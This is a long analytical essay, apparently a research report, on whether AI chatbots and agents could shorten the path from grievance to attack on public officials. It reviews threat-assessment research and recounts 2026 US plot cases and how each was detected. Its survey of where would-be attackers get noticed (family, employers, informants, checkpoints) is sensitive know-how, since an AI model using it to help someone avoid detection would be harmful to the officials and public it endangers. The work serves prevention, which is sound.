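# Would AI assistance shorten the path from grievance to attack on public officials?

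## What the question means and which stages it concerns

Targeted violence is planned violence against a victim or place the attacker chose beforehand. It includes attacks on legislators, judges, mayors and other public officials, as well as many school and workplace shootings. The term spread among American police in the 1990s, when Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) argued in *Threat Assessment* that officers knew how to solve such crimes but had little guidance on preventing them. Two of the three worked for the US Secret Service, which guards the president. They started from the view that violence is "a process, as well as an act", in which attackers consider, plan and prepare, and other people can often see them doing it.

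If an attack develops over a long period, AI assistance might shorten that period and leave protectors less opportunity to intervene. Whether it does depends on which stages it affects and on what "shorten" means.

### The path and its stages

The best-known description of the run-up to an attack is the pathway model of Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston, two specialists in threat management. It grew out of a Secret Service study of people who had attacked public figures or come close. Their 2022 article in Police Chief Magazine, *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent*, lists six steps: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach and attack.

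For judging technology it helps to cut the path slightly differently. Finding things out and making a plan are separate kinds of work, and a tool could be good at one and poor at the other, so research and planning become two stages. Preparation is here called acquisition and breach is called approach. With grievance as the starting point, the stages are these:

- Grievance is the sense of having suffered a wrong, real or imagined. Most people complain, appeal or let it go. The person who starts along the path cannot leave it alone.
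- Ideation is the arrival of violence as a possible answer. The person may fantasise about it, or begin to identify with earlier attackers.
- Research is gathering information, typically about the target and about past attacks.
- Planning turns that information into decisions about who, when, where and how. A vague wish becomes something with a date and a place.
- Acquisition means getting the means to do harm and making other practical preparations. For some people it takes no effort, because they already own what they intend to use.
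- Approach is the attempt to get near the target, sometimes with a trial visit beforehand. By this stage the attack may be close, though some people still turn back.

An invented example shows how someone can leave the path. A man loses his small business after a long permit dispute with the city and comes to blame one councillor. He starts telling himself that she deserves to be hurt. He spends his evenings reading about her and stops seeing friends. One night he tells his sister that the councillor will be sorry soon. The remark frightens her, and she rings the police, who pass the call to an officer who handles such cases. Two people visit the man and learn that he has unpaid debts, has slept badly for weeks and has given up on an appeal he could still lodge. They put him in touch with a legal adviser and a doctor, and his sister agrees to call if his mood worsens. The councillor's office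 learns whom to ring if he appears. Some months later he has work and seldom mentions her, and the team closes the case after asking what might bring his anger back.

Nobody in that story arrested him or proved that he would have attacked. Fein and colleagues similarly describe the job as making a plan that moves the person away from seeing violence as an option, with help from family, mental health staff and social services. In *Targeted Violence and Terrorism Prevention*, the Texas Department of Public Safety tells the public that there is always a chance to get off the pathway.

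### What the model cannot do

Most people with a grievance never move on to anything worse. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* notes that many people have passing thoughts of violence and most do not act on them. For political extremism, *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that millions may sympathise with a terrorist organisation's goal while one in a thousand acts on it.

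Nobody has a good explanation for why one person with a grievance turns to violence and others do not. Corner and Taylor (2023), in *Grievance-fuelled violence*, found almost 100 models of how people come to such violence, most with thin theoretical or empirical support. People with very different beginnings commit similar attacks, and the same kind of beginning can lead to very different outcomes.

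People can also move back and forth between the stages, occupy several at once or skip some altogether, as Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026) point out in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*. Of the 175 American mass shooters they studied, 99 left some identifiable trace of research or planning. The other 76 either skipped those stages or left no record of them that anyone found, and the data cannot distinguish these two cases.

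A deeper limit of such models is that researchers start with people who attacked and work backwards, which shows what attackers have in common but not how many harmless people share it. Schildkraut and colleagues found that 86% of the shooters they studied had told someone of their intentions, but they had selected those 171 shootings from 370 because those cases had warning signs. If none of the remaining shooters had told anyone, the share would fall to about 40%. Jensen and colleagues complain more generally that most studies of radicalisation have no control group.

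*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) compared violent with non-violent people by asking 257 adults who admitted making an explicit threat which warning behaviours they had shown and whether they had later become violent. Those who had researched, planned or prepared for an attack had roughly three times the odds of becoming violent. That is less than three times the risk: if one in ten of the others became violent, one in four of this group would. Non-violent threateners also showed plenty of warning behaviours. The respondents were online survey workers reporting on themselves, and physical violence after a threat includes much besides attacks on officials.

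The model describes attackers but does not predict them, and the rarity of attacks makes this hard to fix. Suppose one in a thousand sympathisers will attack, as estimated, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the rest. Among 100,000 sympathisers, it would flag 90 of the 100 future attackers and 4,995 harmless people. Fewer than two in every hundred people flagged would be dangerous, and no real test is nearly as accurate as this hypothetical one. Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) likewise concluded in *Threat Assessment* that statistical formulas will probably never be useful for predicting rare attacks in general.

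### How protectors notice someone

Threat assessment developed in response to this limit. It means judging from a person's behaviour whether they are moving towards violence, and intervening before it happens. Borum and colleagues base this judgement on whether the person has recently done things that suggest movement towards a particular target. They do not rely on profiles, because most people who fit one are harmless and some attackers do not fit it. Nor do they rely on spoken or written threats, because many people who make threats pose no danger and some dangerous people never make a threat.

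A detection point is a moment on the path when another person or a system can notice the attacker and act. Weston and Calhoun divide this work into detecting, reporting and acting, and a detection point does little good if any of these fails. Much of what people do on the path is legal, so the warning signs rarely look like crimes. They may be target practice by someone with a deep grudge, or repeated questions about an official's habits.

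The most familiar detection point is leakage, which means telling someone other than the target, openly or by hints, of an intent to do harm. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, include diaries and online posts as well as conversation, provided that someone could discover them before the act. They recall that the man who killed Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968 had told a garbage collector weeks earlier that he would do it. The collector did not report the threat, so the leakage did not help prevent the killing.

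Under Meloy and O'Toole's definition, a confession typed to a chatbot plausibly counts as leakage if someone at the company running it can read the confession, since the definition leaves room for means of communication not yet invented. If the software runs on the user's own computer, the confession is closer to an entry in a locked diary.

A referral is a report by an AI company to the police about a user who seems likely to harm someone. A false alarm is a harmless person flagged as dangerous, like the 4,995 above. A near-lethal approacher is someone whom guards or police stop with a weapon on the way to attack a public figure. Such people matter to research because they came close to carrying out an attack but were caught first.

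### Four meanings of "shorten"

A path can be shorter because it takes less time, demands less skill, involves fewer other people or has fewer steps. These changes often occur together, but each weakens protection in a different way.

Less planning time leaves fewer days for someone to notice, and fewer days for a team to respond once someone has. Schildkraut and colleagues could determine how long 63 shooters spent planning. The average was 303 days, and the range was from the same day to more than nine years. If, purely for illustration, there were a 2% chance each week that somebody would notice and stop the person, the chance of stopping him over 43 weeks, roughly the average, would be 58%. Halving the time would reduce it to 35%. In reality, the chances are concentrated around particular acts, such as a remark at dinner or a visit to the target's office, so a tool that only shortens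 the reading between those acts would reduce the chance of stopping him by much less than this calculation suggests.

If an attack required less skill, each individual would be as visible as before, but more of the people who already want to do harm would be able to attempt one, so the number of cases would grow. Assessors also routinely judge whether a subject is organised enough to develop and carry out a plan, which is one of Borum and colleagues' ten key questions. If software can do some of the organising, a subject's disorganisation should reassure them less than it used to.

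A shorter path could mean that fewer people are involved, and this meaning should probably worry protectors most, because plots come to light through other people. Jensen and colleagues examined ideologically motivated plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021. An informant's involvement and a bystander's tip were each associated with a more than 90% lower likelihood of success, and plots whose members tried to recruit others were also markedly less likely to succeed. These are associations, and most of the plots had targets other than officials, but the mechanism is clear, since anyone the attacker asks for help can report the plot.

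A tool could remove only so much here, though. Lone offenders in the same data tried to recruit someone in only 16% of their incidents, so most had no accomplice to replace. Their likely witnesses are relatives and friends, since those closest to a plotter are often the first to suspect. *Obstacles and facilitators to intimate bystanders reporting violent extremism or targeted violence* (2023) starts from this premise and draws on interviews with 123 Americans about what would lead them to report. A chatbot threatens this kind of detection only if the plotter confides in it instead of in a relative or friend.

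A plot with fewer steps has fewer points at which it can be detected, because nobody can notice an odd visit or request that the plotter never has to make. Jensen and colleagues found that the typical plot already needed less preparation than in earlier decades, because plotters had moved towards easier targets and easily obtained weapons. Their data stop in 2021, before chatbots came into general use, so AI cannot be the cause. The trend also doesn't apply straightforwardly to officials under guard. Government facilities were among the hardest targets in the data, and 77% of plots against them failed.

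A tool could shorten the path in one sense but not in another. If it saves an attacker a week of reading but replaces no person and removes no step, protectors can mostly tolerate that. A tool that saves no time but replaces the one friend the attacker would otherwise have asked does more harm.

### AI assistance, autonomous hardware and uplift

AI assistance covers chatbots, which answer questions and hold conversations, and agents, which act for the user. Agents search, compare, write messages, fill in forms and make purchases, often through many steps without further instruction. They matter to this question in a way that chatbots do not, because an agent may deal with the outside world in the attacker's place, so that other people receive a message instead of meeting the attacker.

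Who runs the model also matters. A company that hosts a model may be able to see conversations, refuse requests and make referrals. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and then no company sees the conversations.

Autonomous hardware means machines that act at a distance with little or no steering, such as a drone that follows a route by itself. A machine that someone steers throughout is a borderline case, because it provides the distance but still requires the operator's skill and attention. Autonomous hardware matters mainly at the approach stage, when an attacker would otherwise have to get close to people whose job is to notice him.

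The measure for all of these is uplift, which is what a tool adds to a person's ability beyond what a search engine, a library or a knowledgeable acquaintance would provide. A chatbot that gives an attacker a correct and useful answer provides no uplift if he would have found the same answer elsewhere in ten minutes. Even a very capable tool can add little to an easy task, and according to Jensen and colleagues, most plotters of mass-casualty attacks did little more than identify a target and secure a weapon.

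### Two rival expectations

One view is that AI would remove obstacles and witnesses. A person who would once have given up because he was confused or had no help would now have a patient assistant that never becomes alarmed and never tells his family. He might confide in it and stop talking to other people. Agents and autonomous machines would take over errands that used to put him in front of others. On this view, the path gets shorter in all four senses, and detection is lost at the points where it has worked best.

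The other expectation is that AI gives attackers little help and creates new evidence of their intentions. On this view, attacks on officials have seldom failed for lack of information, and most people are held back by reluctance, disorganisation or guards, which a chatbot does little to change. The attacker is also typing his grievance, and perhaps his plan, into a service that may keep a record. Even if he tells nobody else, the company running the service can refuse to assist him, direct him to help or call the police.

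Case histories can help distinguish these possibilities. If AI removes witnesses, attackers who used it should have told fewer people, asked for less help and reached their targets despite starting with less ability than earlier attackers. If it mainly leaves a trail, their preparations should look much like those of earlier attackers, with the addition of conversations that someone could have read in time. The answer may also differ by stage. The trail exists only where someone can read it, which rules out most use of open-weight models.

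## Setting the baseline: what attackers did before they struck

To judge whether AI shortens the path to an attack, we need to know how long the path was before AI and what made it long. For attacks on American public figures, most of what we know about this goes back to one project the Secret Service ran in the 1990s.

### The Exceptional Case Study Project

In the 1980s, a few years after John Hinckley shot President Reagan, the Secret Service faced four more threats to the lives of Reagan and his vice president within 18 months. In two of these cases, an armed person who meant to kill reached a public event. Robert Fein, a psychologist then working with the agency, recalls in KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* that its leaders wanted to understand how such people behave. He and Bryan Vossekuil, a Secret Service agent, searched for every case they could find.

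*Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) describes the Exceptional Case Study Project, which examined 83 people who had attacked a prominent public official or public figure in the United States since 1949, or had approached one in order to attack. Some of the cases had never reached the news. The targets included presidents, judges, members of Congress, city officials, business executives and celebrities. The researchers collected investigative, court and medical records and visited many of the subjects in prison. They told the prisoners that few other people were experts on such attacks, and most were glad to talk.

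Their later handbook for police, *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (2000), reports that 67 of the 83 people acted alone and the other 16 took part in six group attacks. Forty-three carried out an attack, and the remaining 40 were near-lethal approachers. Including both kinds is unusual, and it makes the project more useful to protectors than a list of successful attacks would be.

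Almost nobody in the study acted on impulse. The idea of an assassination grew over weeks, months or years, fed by news images, films and books about earlier attackers. The handbook gives only this range, not a typical duration, though the difference between weeks and years matters to anyone hoping to intervene. Most subjects then took several practical steps, such as choosing a target and obtaining a weapon, and some rehearsed. Planning filled a few subjects' days and gave them a sense of purpose, while others kept up a normal appearance. More than half had suffered a major loss or setback in the year before.

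Political motives explained few of the incidents. Fame or notoriety was a motive in 38% of them. Other motives were revenge, attention for a problem, money, a special relationship with the target, and death at the hands of the police. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes a passage from the 1999 paper in which Fein and Vossekuil allow that one lone attacker, the man who killed Robert Kennedy, might have had a mainly political motive, though they thought he had probably wanted notoriety more.

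Many subjects were willing to change targets because the target was often a means to another end. Randy Borum, who worked on the study, told KUNC that about half of them had considered more than one. One man had settled on his governor until he heard that the vice president was coming to the area. He knew from his reading that nobody had tried to kill a sitting vice president, and he hoped to get his own chapter in the history books. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues add in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts* that the final choice often depended on opportunity, or on the attacker's belief that someone else was out of reach. Security around one official could therefore lead an attacker to choose a different target.

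None of the project's 43 attackers had directly threatened the target beforehand. Among all 83 subjects, fewer than one in ten had made a direct threat to the target or to a law enforcement agency, but two-thirds had spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering an attack. That last figure includes private journals and diaries as well as remarks to relatives, friends and colleagues, though people often repeat it as if two-thirds had told someone. The share whose intentions reached another person in time must be lower, and nobody can say by how much.

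People who make threats may still be dangerous. Fein and Vossekuil point out that a prompt response to a threat may have stopped many people, who would therefore not appear in the study. The National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) lists five samples of people who had directly threatened a public figure. Across the samples, between 21% and 41% went on to approach that person, though an approach is far short of an attack.

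Like most research on attackers, the project has no comparison group. Its list of cases also depends on what the authorities knew. A man who took a gun to a rally, lost his nerve and drove home would appear only if the authorities found out. Other researchers cannot recheck the work. McCauley, Moskalenko and Van Son, in *Characteristics of Lone-Wolf Violent Offenders*, asked for the original case files and learned that the project's researchers did not have them and did not know whether they still existed. Those files might have shown whether the 40 near-lethal approachers had told more people, or needed more help, than the 43 who attacked.

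### What changed after 1995

*Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015* (Meloy and Amman, 2016) starts roughly where Fein and Vossekuil's count ended. Meloy and Amman searched Google year by year for news reports and found 56 incidents, with 58 attackers and 58 victims. Two people coded each case separately and mostly agreed. An incident counted only if the attacker got physically close to the target, sent a weapon from a distance, or entered a private place where he believed the target was, so the study leaves out people whom guards or police stopped earlier.

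Some things had stayed the same. Nearly all the attackers were men, most used a gun, and most attacks were face to face. Of the 39 attackers for whom the information existed, only two had threatened the target directly.

The differences are harder to interpret. Meloy and Amman found a desire for fame in only one of the 58 attackers. Most of the motives they could identify were personal and angry, and the most common was dissatisfaction with a court or another government process. They suggest that the internet may now offer an easier route to fame. But they interviewed no attackers, whereas Fein and Vossekuil interviewed more than 20, and a wish for fame is the sort of thing people reveal in interviews.

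Officials made up 38% of the victims, down from 68% in the earlier project. The attackers also looked far more violent. Of the 36 whose history was known, 28 had a record of criminal violence, while only a fifth of the earlier subjects had an arrest for a violent crime. Part of this difference must come from who was in the sample. Eleven of the victims were athletes, several of whom met their attackers in or around nightclubs, and seven attackers struck during another violent crime. An assessor can learn very little from such cases about someone with a grudge against an official.

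Without the athletes, musicians and other celebrities, 13 politicians and nine judges remain, or about one a year. Numbers this small are normal in the field. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Secret Service* (2026) counts ten presidents in American history who were directly assaulted by an assassin. At one case a year, even a large effect of AI on how long the path from grievance to attack takes would need many years to show up in such counts.

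News reports also contained too little for Meloy and Amman to code seven of the eight warning behaviours they looked for, including leakage and steps along the pathway. So for the two decades in which attackers moved online, the study has no planning times and no figure for how many attackers told somebody. A U.S. Secret Service (2015) study of attacks on federal facilities and officials, which Youngblood (2025), a retired supervisor at the agency, summarises, fills a little of this gap. In 44% of the 43 attacks between 2001 and 2013, an attacker had communicated his intent to others, and only a few attackers had directly threatened the target. The 44% is lower than the earlier two-thirds, but the two studies covered different kinds of target and may not have counted the same things, so it is weak evidence that attackers had become less likely to tell others.

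### European politicians and the British royal family

Meloy and Amman report the main results of European research led by the psychiatrist David James, which gives more weight to mental disorder. In a 2007 study of attacks on western European politicians, over half ended in death or serious injury. The worst outcomes came from attackers who were mentally disordered, fixated and not driven by ideology. Direct threats to the target were again rare. In a 2008 study of the British royal family, James and colleagues found that grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance, strongly predicted who would approach a member of the family.

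Fein and Vossekuil had concluded that mental illness only rarely plays a key role, but they disagree with James and colleagues less than this suggests. They found a history of delusional ideas in 43% of their subjects, but argued that the illness seldom caused the attack and that most of the ill attackers could still plan one. James and colleagues were instead asking who did the most damage.

Both European studies have limits as a baseline. The research on politicians again covers only attacks. The royal study measures approaches, and the factors that predict who will turn up at a palace may not predict who will attack a councillor. In a survey of New Zealand's members of parliament, which Meloy and Amman also cite, 87% of members reported harassment, and 15% of those said that the harasser had attacked them. Most of these incidents would not appear in a study based on news reports.

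### How long planning took

The available figures on how long attackers took are for active shooters, people who set out to shoot others in a populated place, rather than for attackers of public figures. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) used police files on 63 American shooters from 2000 to 2013. They report that 77% spent a week or longer planning and 46% spent a week or longer preparing, which meant obtaining the means for the attack. They define planning as everything from deciding to be violent to choosing victims and settling the practical details, so it includes research.

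The 77% figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers could establish planning time in only 34 of the 63 cases, so the figure must describe about 26 of those 34 people. If everyone in the other 29 cases had planned for less than a week, the share would fall to 41%. That is an extreme assumption, and every file contained some evidence of planning, but planning happens mostly in a person's head, so its length is often hard to establish.

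The 63 cases were not typical either. The researchers left out shootings that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, and kept only cases with extensive records. Compared with the other 97 shootings in an earlier FBI count, these killed more people, ended in the shooter's suicide more often, and were more likely to have happened in a school or a house of worship. According to *FBI Active Shooter Report 2025*, the security consultancy TAL Global's summary of the bureau's latest annual count, 68% of that year's incidents involved planning. So perhaps a third of such attacks may have no long path to shorten.

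A one-week threshold is also of little use for estimating how long attackers typically planned. Schildkraut and colleagues' average of 303 days for mass shooters is consistent with the FBI's figures, since a few people who plan for years will raise the average far above the time most people spend planning.

These durations may carry over less well to attacks on guarded national politicians. Only 14% of the shooters had approached or watched the target beforehand, and only 10% had researched the site. Silver and colleagues think this is because the shooters often attacked people and places they already knew. Someone who wants to reach a guarded politician presumably has more to find out. The FBI pattern may fit less guarded officials quite well, since Meloy and Amman found that 39% of the targets in their study knew the attacker personally and that politicians and judges were often attacked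 at work. They suggest that long planning may be unnecessary when an official's routine is predictable, which could shorten the time between decision and attack, but they did not measure that time.

### What held attackers back

Silver and colleagues' two durations hint that much of the path consists of thinking rather than tasks, since far more attackers spend a week planning than spend a week preparing. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, by Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), goes into more detail. It covers 198 variables for 55 lone-actor terrorists in Europe and North America, of whom 74% carried out an attack and the rest reached advanced preparation before their arrest. The researchers picked cases with plenty of information, had police files for only five of them, and relied on one person for the coding. Most lone-actor terrorists attack civilians, so their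 obstacles may differ from those of someone targeting an official. Like every other study here, this one includes nobody who thought about an attack and dropped the idea, so we can only infer what stopped such people.

At the ideation stage, the most likely obstacle is a lack of nerve, meaning that a person is unwilling to kill or doubts that they can. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people have an innate moral barrier against killing, which lone attackers may find harder to overcome than members of a group do. In 78% of their cases the person had taken in outside encouragement or justification for violence. In 44% an identifiable event had triggered the start of planning, which fits the setbacks that Fein and Vossekuil found in the year before an attack. Schuurman and colleagues also think that motivation fades unless the person believes the attack is feasible. A man who does nothing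 for eight months may be unwilling to kill, or he may want to but doubt that he can, and none of these studies can distinguish the two. The distinction matters because AI advice could remove the doubt more easily than the unwillingness.

A lack of knowledge seems to have held few attackers back. The active shooters seldom researched the site, and many attackers of public figures knew their target. Schuurman and colleagues could confirm that the person had used the internet to find information on a target in only 11% of the lone-actor cases. This figure is probably too low, since they had no information in 44% of cases and many of the attacks came early in the internet's history. Reconnaissance in person was more common, at 38%. But all these people found out enough, and anyone who gave up because they couldn't would be missing from the data.

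The same problem is worse at the planning stage. Fein told KUNC that an attacker of a public official has to be organised "at least to some extent", and most of his mentally ill subjects were. But he and Vossekuil note in their handbook that severe untreated mental illness usually disables a person's ability to solve problems. Disorganisation may therefore have stopped many people from getting far enough to appear in the study. If so, planning help could plausibly lower the obstacle that the case histories reveal least about.

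Money mattered little. Only 13% of the lone actors tried to raise funds beyond their ordinary income, though the researchers had no information on another 29%. Many attackers also already had weapons or experience with them. McCauley and colleagues report that 71% of the subjects in the Exceptional Case Study Project had used weapons outside the military, far above the 27% to 43% they estimate for Americans in general. Fewer than half of the lone actors who used firearms had obtained them specifically for the attack. Only 35% had taken any firearms training, and Schuurman and colleagues think this lack of skill may explain why lone attackers kill fewer people than groups do. It may therefore have limited the harm more than the number of attempts. Getting a weapon may be harder in countries with stricter gun laws, but none of these studies measures how many people try and fail.

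The firmest evidence concerns access to targets. At least 60% of the lone actors faced some constraint when choosing a target, most often how reachable or well protected it was. The researchers could not tell for another 33%, and only 7% clearly faced none. Some constraints were personal, such as a fear that friends or relatives would be among the victims. Fein and Vossekuil's subjects likewise dropped targets they thought unapproachable, and 40 of the 83 got close to a target without managing to attack. Meloy and Amman add that most attackers of public figures want to survive. Of the 47 who were alive and able to flee afterwards, 35 fled. They infer that visible, close security would probably deter at least some people because it lowers the chance of escape, but no study has tested this by counting the people it deterred.

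Attackers seem to have worried surprisingly little about being noticed before the day of the attack. Only 26% of the lone actors took steps to keep the plot secret, while 86% had made their extreme convictions known to others and 26% had revealed a specific intention, such as a plan to kill a particular person. In Schuurman and colleagues' reconstruction of the average timeline, people began to voice their convictions, and then their intent, before most of the practical preparation started. Attackers rarely warned the target, which Meloy and Amman attribute to a wish to succeed, but many were less careful with friends, relatives or strangers online. For most of those in the data, then, the risk of discovery did not slow the path to attack, and their openness gave other people a chance to stop them.

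## Finding where attackers are noticed now

Researchers who study past attackers have recorded much more about what the attacker did than about who noticed and what that person did next. Four American cases from 2026 help fill this gap, because prosecutors explained in court papers how each one was discovered. They show where people get noticed today, whether or not any of the accused used AI. The prosecutors' accounts are allegations until tested in court, and defendants in two of the cases have pleaded not guilty.

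These four cases are also unrepresentative. The Justice Department issues no press release when a sister's worried call leads to a doctor's appointment and some follow-up, so the public cases lean towards people who were noticed late and faced serious charges. Three of the four concerned the president or an event he attended, and a threatened mayor could not expect the same response.

### The detection points, stage by stage

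Other people can notice an attacker at seven main points.

| Detection point | Usual stage | Who notices, and what they see | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official's own office | Grievance onwards | Staff who read letters, emails and messages that become obsessive or menacing | Staff pass them to people who can find out who the writer is and what else he is doing |
| Family and friends | Ideation to acquisition | Changed talk, new weapons, a job given up, a trip that makes no sense | They tell someone who can visit, and the visit happens soon |
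| Employers | Ideation and research | Colleagues, managers or IT staff see remarks, absences or searches on a work computer | The employer tells the police as well as dealing with the person as a staff problem |
| Online contacts | Ideation to planning | Group members and moderators see statements of intent or talk of a target | Somebody reports a screen name, and police connect it to a real person |
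| Informants | Planning and acquisition | People already in touch with the police receive a request for help | Police judge how serious the person is and step in before he or she can do harm |
| Purchases | Acquisition | Sellers see a sale, and people at home see what arrives | Somebody connects the purchase with what the buyer has been saying |
| The checkpoint | Approach | Guards see an armed person, or one who will not stop | Guards stop the person within seconds |

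In every row except the last, the witness depends on someone else to act. Many of these signs also look ordinary to most people who see them. A dealer who sells a shotgun to a 19-year-old sees a normal sale, but the buyer's mother, who knows he has left his job and is about to travel to meet strangers, has much more reason to worry.

### The June plot and a mother's phone call

On 14 June 2026 the White House hosted a cage-fighting show called UFC Freedom 250, with the president in the front row. A grand jury in Ohio later indicted eight men on charges of conspiring to attack it with drones and guns and to murder officials. Two of them have pleaded not guilty, according to 2 News' *Trump UFC FBI Arrests*.

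Members of the group began talking to each other around March, and the more serious ones later moved to an encrypted chat app, according to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*. The prosecutor in charge said they settled on the June event only at the start of that month. The largest chat on one defendant's phone had about 19 people, according to an affidavit described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FBI thwarted attack targeting White House UFC show, director says* (2026). Public accounts trace the investigation to the mother of a 19-year-old member in Ohio, who lived with his parents, rather than to anyone in the chat.

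The mother called the authorities on 10 June, four days before the White House UFC event. Her son had quit his job and spent about $3,000 of graduation money, much of it on guns and ammunition, according to affidavits summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mother's tip helped unravel White House UFC drone plot* (2026). She had seen him looking at a map of the Washington area, and he was about to leave for the weekend to join people he had met online. The family had also heard him make worrying remarks for months.

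*How a mother's phone calls to police helped uncover the alleged UFC* (Date, 2026), an ABC News report, describes recordings of a mother's calls about her son. She first rang her cousin, the chief deputy at the county sheriff's office. He rang the dispatch centre and asked for an officer to visit, in case she did not ring herself. She did, and told the dispatcher she wanted a report on record. The family had already taken the guns out of her son's room. She said they did not know what he wanted to do, except that he meant to join a group to "fight the corrupt government".

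That evening the sheriff's office took him to a hospital and sought an emergency admission because of homicidal thoughts. The next day it called the FBI. Agents searched his phone, found the group's messages, and interviewed him at the hospital, where he allegedly admitted to the plan. By the end of the weekend they had arrested five men in four states.

The mother knew that her son had guns, a departure date and new friends she did not trust. She did not know about the plot to attack the White House, but what she knew was enough for a local officer to act on. Her son's hospital admission kept him from travelling while others worked out what he had been part of. The FBI then used his phone to find people his mother had never heard of.

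Stopping him alone would probably not have stopped the plot. A man who was supposed to travel with him lost contact after the arrest but allegedly arranged for someone else to pick him up, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026). A third man had set off for Washington, but the car broke down on the way, the prosecutor said in WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026).

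It is hard to say what the call prevented. DroneXL, a trade site for drone operators, found no mention of finished explosive drones in the June complaints. One man had allegedly written that he had one drone and was working on more. Agents did seize guns from several homes. The July indictment lists drones and explosives among the support the men allegedly conspired to provide, but a conspiracy charge does not require that anyone had built them. Associated Press (2026) reported that the court records leave it unclear how close the men could have come. The deputy director of the Secret Service said the event was never at risk, though he had an obvious reason to be reassuring.

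Somebody could have called sooner, but a call in April would have revealed an angry young man with no target, since the group had not chosen one. A threat assessment team can still work with that sort of case, and it would have been easier than the one the FBI faced in June.

### The contractor who took his computer to IT

In late January, a mechanical engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration used his work computer to look up past assassination attempts and where senior officials lived. He then asked the agency's IT department to delete his search history. That request led to the investigation, according to NHPR's *Nashua man, FAA employee charged with threatening the president* (2026).

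The agency's IT staff reported the searches internally, and the agency passed the information to the Secret Service and suspended the contractor, according to the complaint described in The Hill's *FAA contractor charged with threatening to kill Trump* (2026). On 3 February a Secret Service agent and a local police officer visited him at home. He admitted the searches, apologized, and said he was depressed and in therapy. He also owned three guns. On 21 April he emailed the White House under his own name, allegedly writing that he would kill the president. Agents arrested him two weeks later.

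The colleagues did about as well as anyone could ask. No more than a couple of weeks passed between the searches and the visit. But another eleven weeks passed before the email, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone stayed in touch with him. He had a political grievance, an interest in earlier attackers, access to guns and a bout of depression, which together would normally justify a second conversation. His suspension may have made that harder by taking him away from the colleagues who had noticed him.

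He may never have intended to attack anyone. He told the agents he had no interest in assassinations and had looked them up as part of a cycle of thoughts. Attackers in the Secret Service research rarely threatened their target directly, whereas he did so under his own name. The IT staff could not have known any of this in January, but they only had to pass on what they had seen.

### The Albany woman and the informants

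In August federal prosecutors in New York charged a 35-year-old woman with attempting to support the Islamic State. They allege that she planned to bomb the state capitol in Albany on a day when senators were meeting. The FBI learned about her because the person she asked for help making explosives was an informant, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI foils New York woman's alleged ISIS attack plan on state capitol*.

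Three paid informants posing as members of the group then dealt with her for about five weeks. Raw Story's *Disturbing details emerge after FBI disrupts woman's plot to kill lawmakers* (2026), which quotes the complaint at length, describes the informants as driving the conversations. One wrote out what she had said in messages she had deleted and asked her to confirm it. Another gave her money for materials. WAMC's *Albany woman planned to bomb State Capitol, federal prosecutors say* (2026) reports that the device they eventually showed her was a dummy and that agents arrested her at that meeting. A judge ordered her held until trial.

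The main question for a court may be how much of this she would have done without the informants. That doubt also limits what the case can show about attackers. Without them, she might have got no answer and given up within a week, or she might have found someone who really would help. The case does show how she was noticed. She couldn't make a device herself, so she went looking for someone who could, and the person she found was working for the police.

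Informants can detect would-be attackers this way only if the attackers need to ask for help. An attacker cannot easily tell informants from real helpers, so every request carries a risk. A chatbot that answered such a request would solve the attacker's problem without that risk. A refusal may do more than withhold the answer, because the person must then either give up or go back to asking people, some of whom will tell the police.

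### The correspondents' dinner

On 25 April a man with a shotgun, a pistol and several knives ran through a Secret Service checkpoint at the hotel where the president was attending the White House Correspondents' Association dinner. Officers stopped him before he reached the ballroom. One officer survived a shot that hit his protective vest. Prosecutors say the accused man fired it, which his lawyers dispute. The accused man has pleaded not guilty to the original charges, has not yet entered a plea to a terrorism charge added in November, and faces trial in September 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Cole Tomas Allen faces 5 counts as grand jury adds terrorism charge* (2026).

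He had booked his room on 6 April, 19 days before the dinner, and travelled across the country by train. Tucker, Kunzelman and Durkin Richer (2026) write in *Man charged with attempted assassination of Trump* that planning took at least several weeks. He had bought the guns earlier, in October 2023 and August 2025, and investigators found both sales in state and federal records after the attack. Neither sale would have meant much by itself, and nobody looking at the records in 2025 could have known about a dinner in 2026.

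His relatives had seen parts of it. According to the White House, his sister told investigators that he often made radical statements and talked of doing "something" about the state of the world. News 12 reported that she also said he practised regularly at shooting ranges and kept guns at their parents' house without the parents knowing. It is unclear how much of this she knew beforehand. The tutoring company where he had worked part-time for six years said it was shocked.

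Connecticut police said somebody first contacted them about the suspect at 10:49 p.m., about two hours after the shooting, according to Connecticut Public's *Family called Connecticut police about suspect in D.C. Correspondents' Dinner shooting* (2026). A law enforcement official identified that person as the suspect's brother, who had received his writings. Early reports had suggested that the family warned police in time, and the president said the day after the shooting that relatives had raised concerns with Connecticut police before the event.

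The time in the police statement fits the other evidence. The accused man had scheduled an email to his family and a former employer for just before he approached the checkpoint, according to the Justice Department's *Suspect in White House Correspondents' Dinner Shooting Charged with Attempt to Assassinate* (2026). In it, he apologised for not speaking earlier, because "doing so would have made none of this possible". If he meant this, he thought that telling his family would have stopped him, and he was probably right. Even a relative who opened the email at once would have had only minutes to act, whereas in the Ohio case an evening passed between the first phone call and the hospital.

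Therefore, only the last detection point in the case worked. Checkpoints don't depend on anyone's suspicions, but they leave no margin for error, put officers in the line of fire, and protect only the officials who have them.

### What makes relatives and colleagues report

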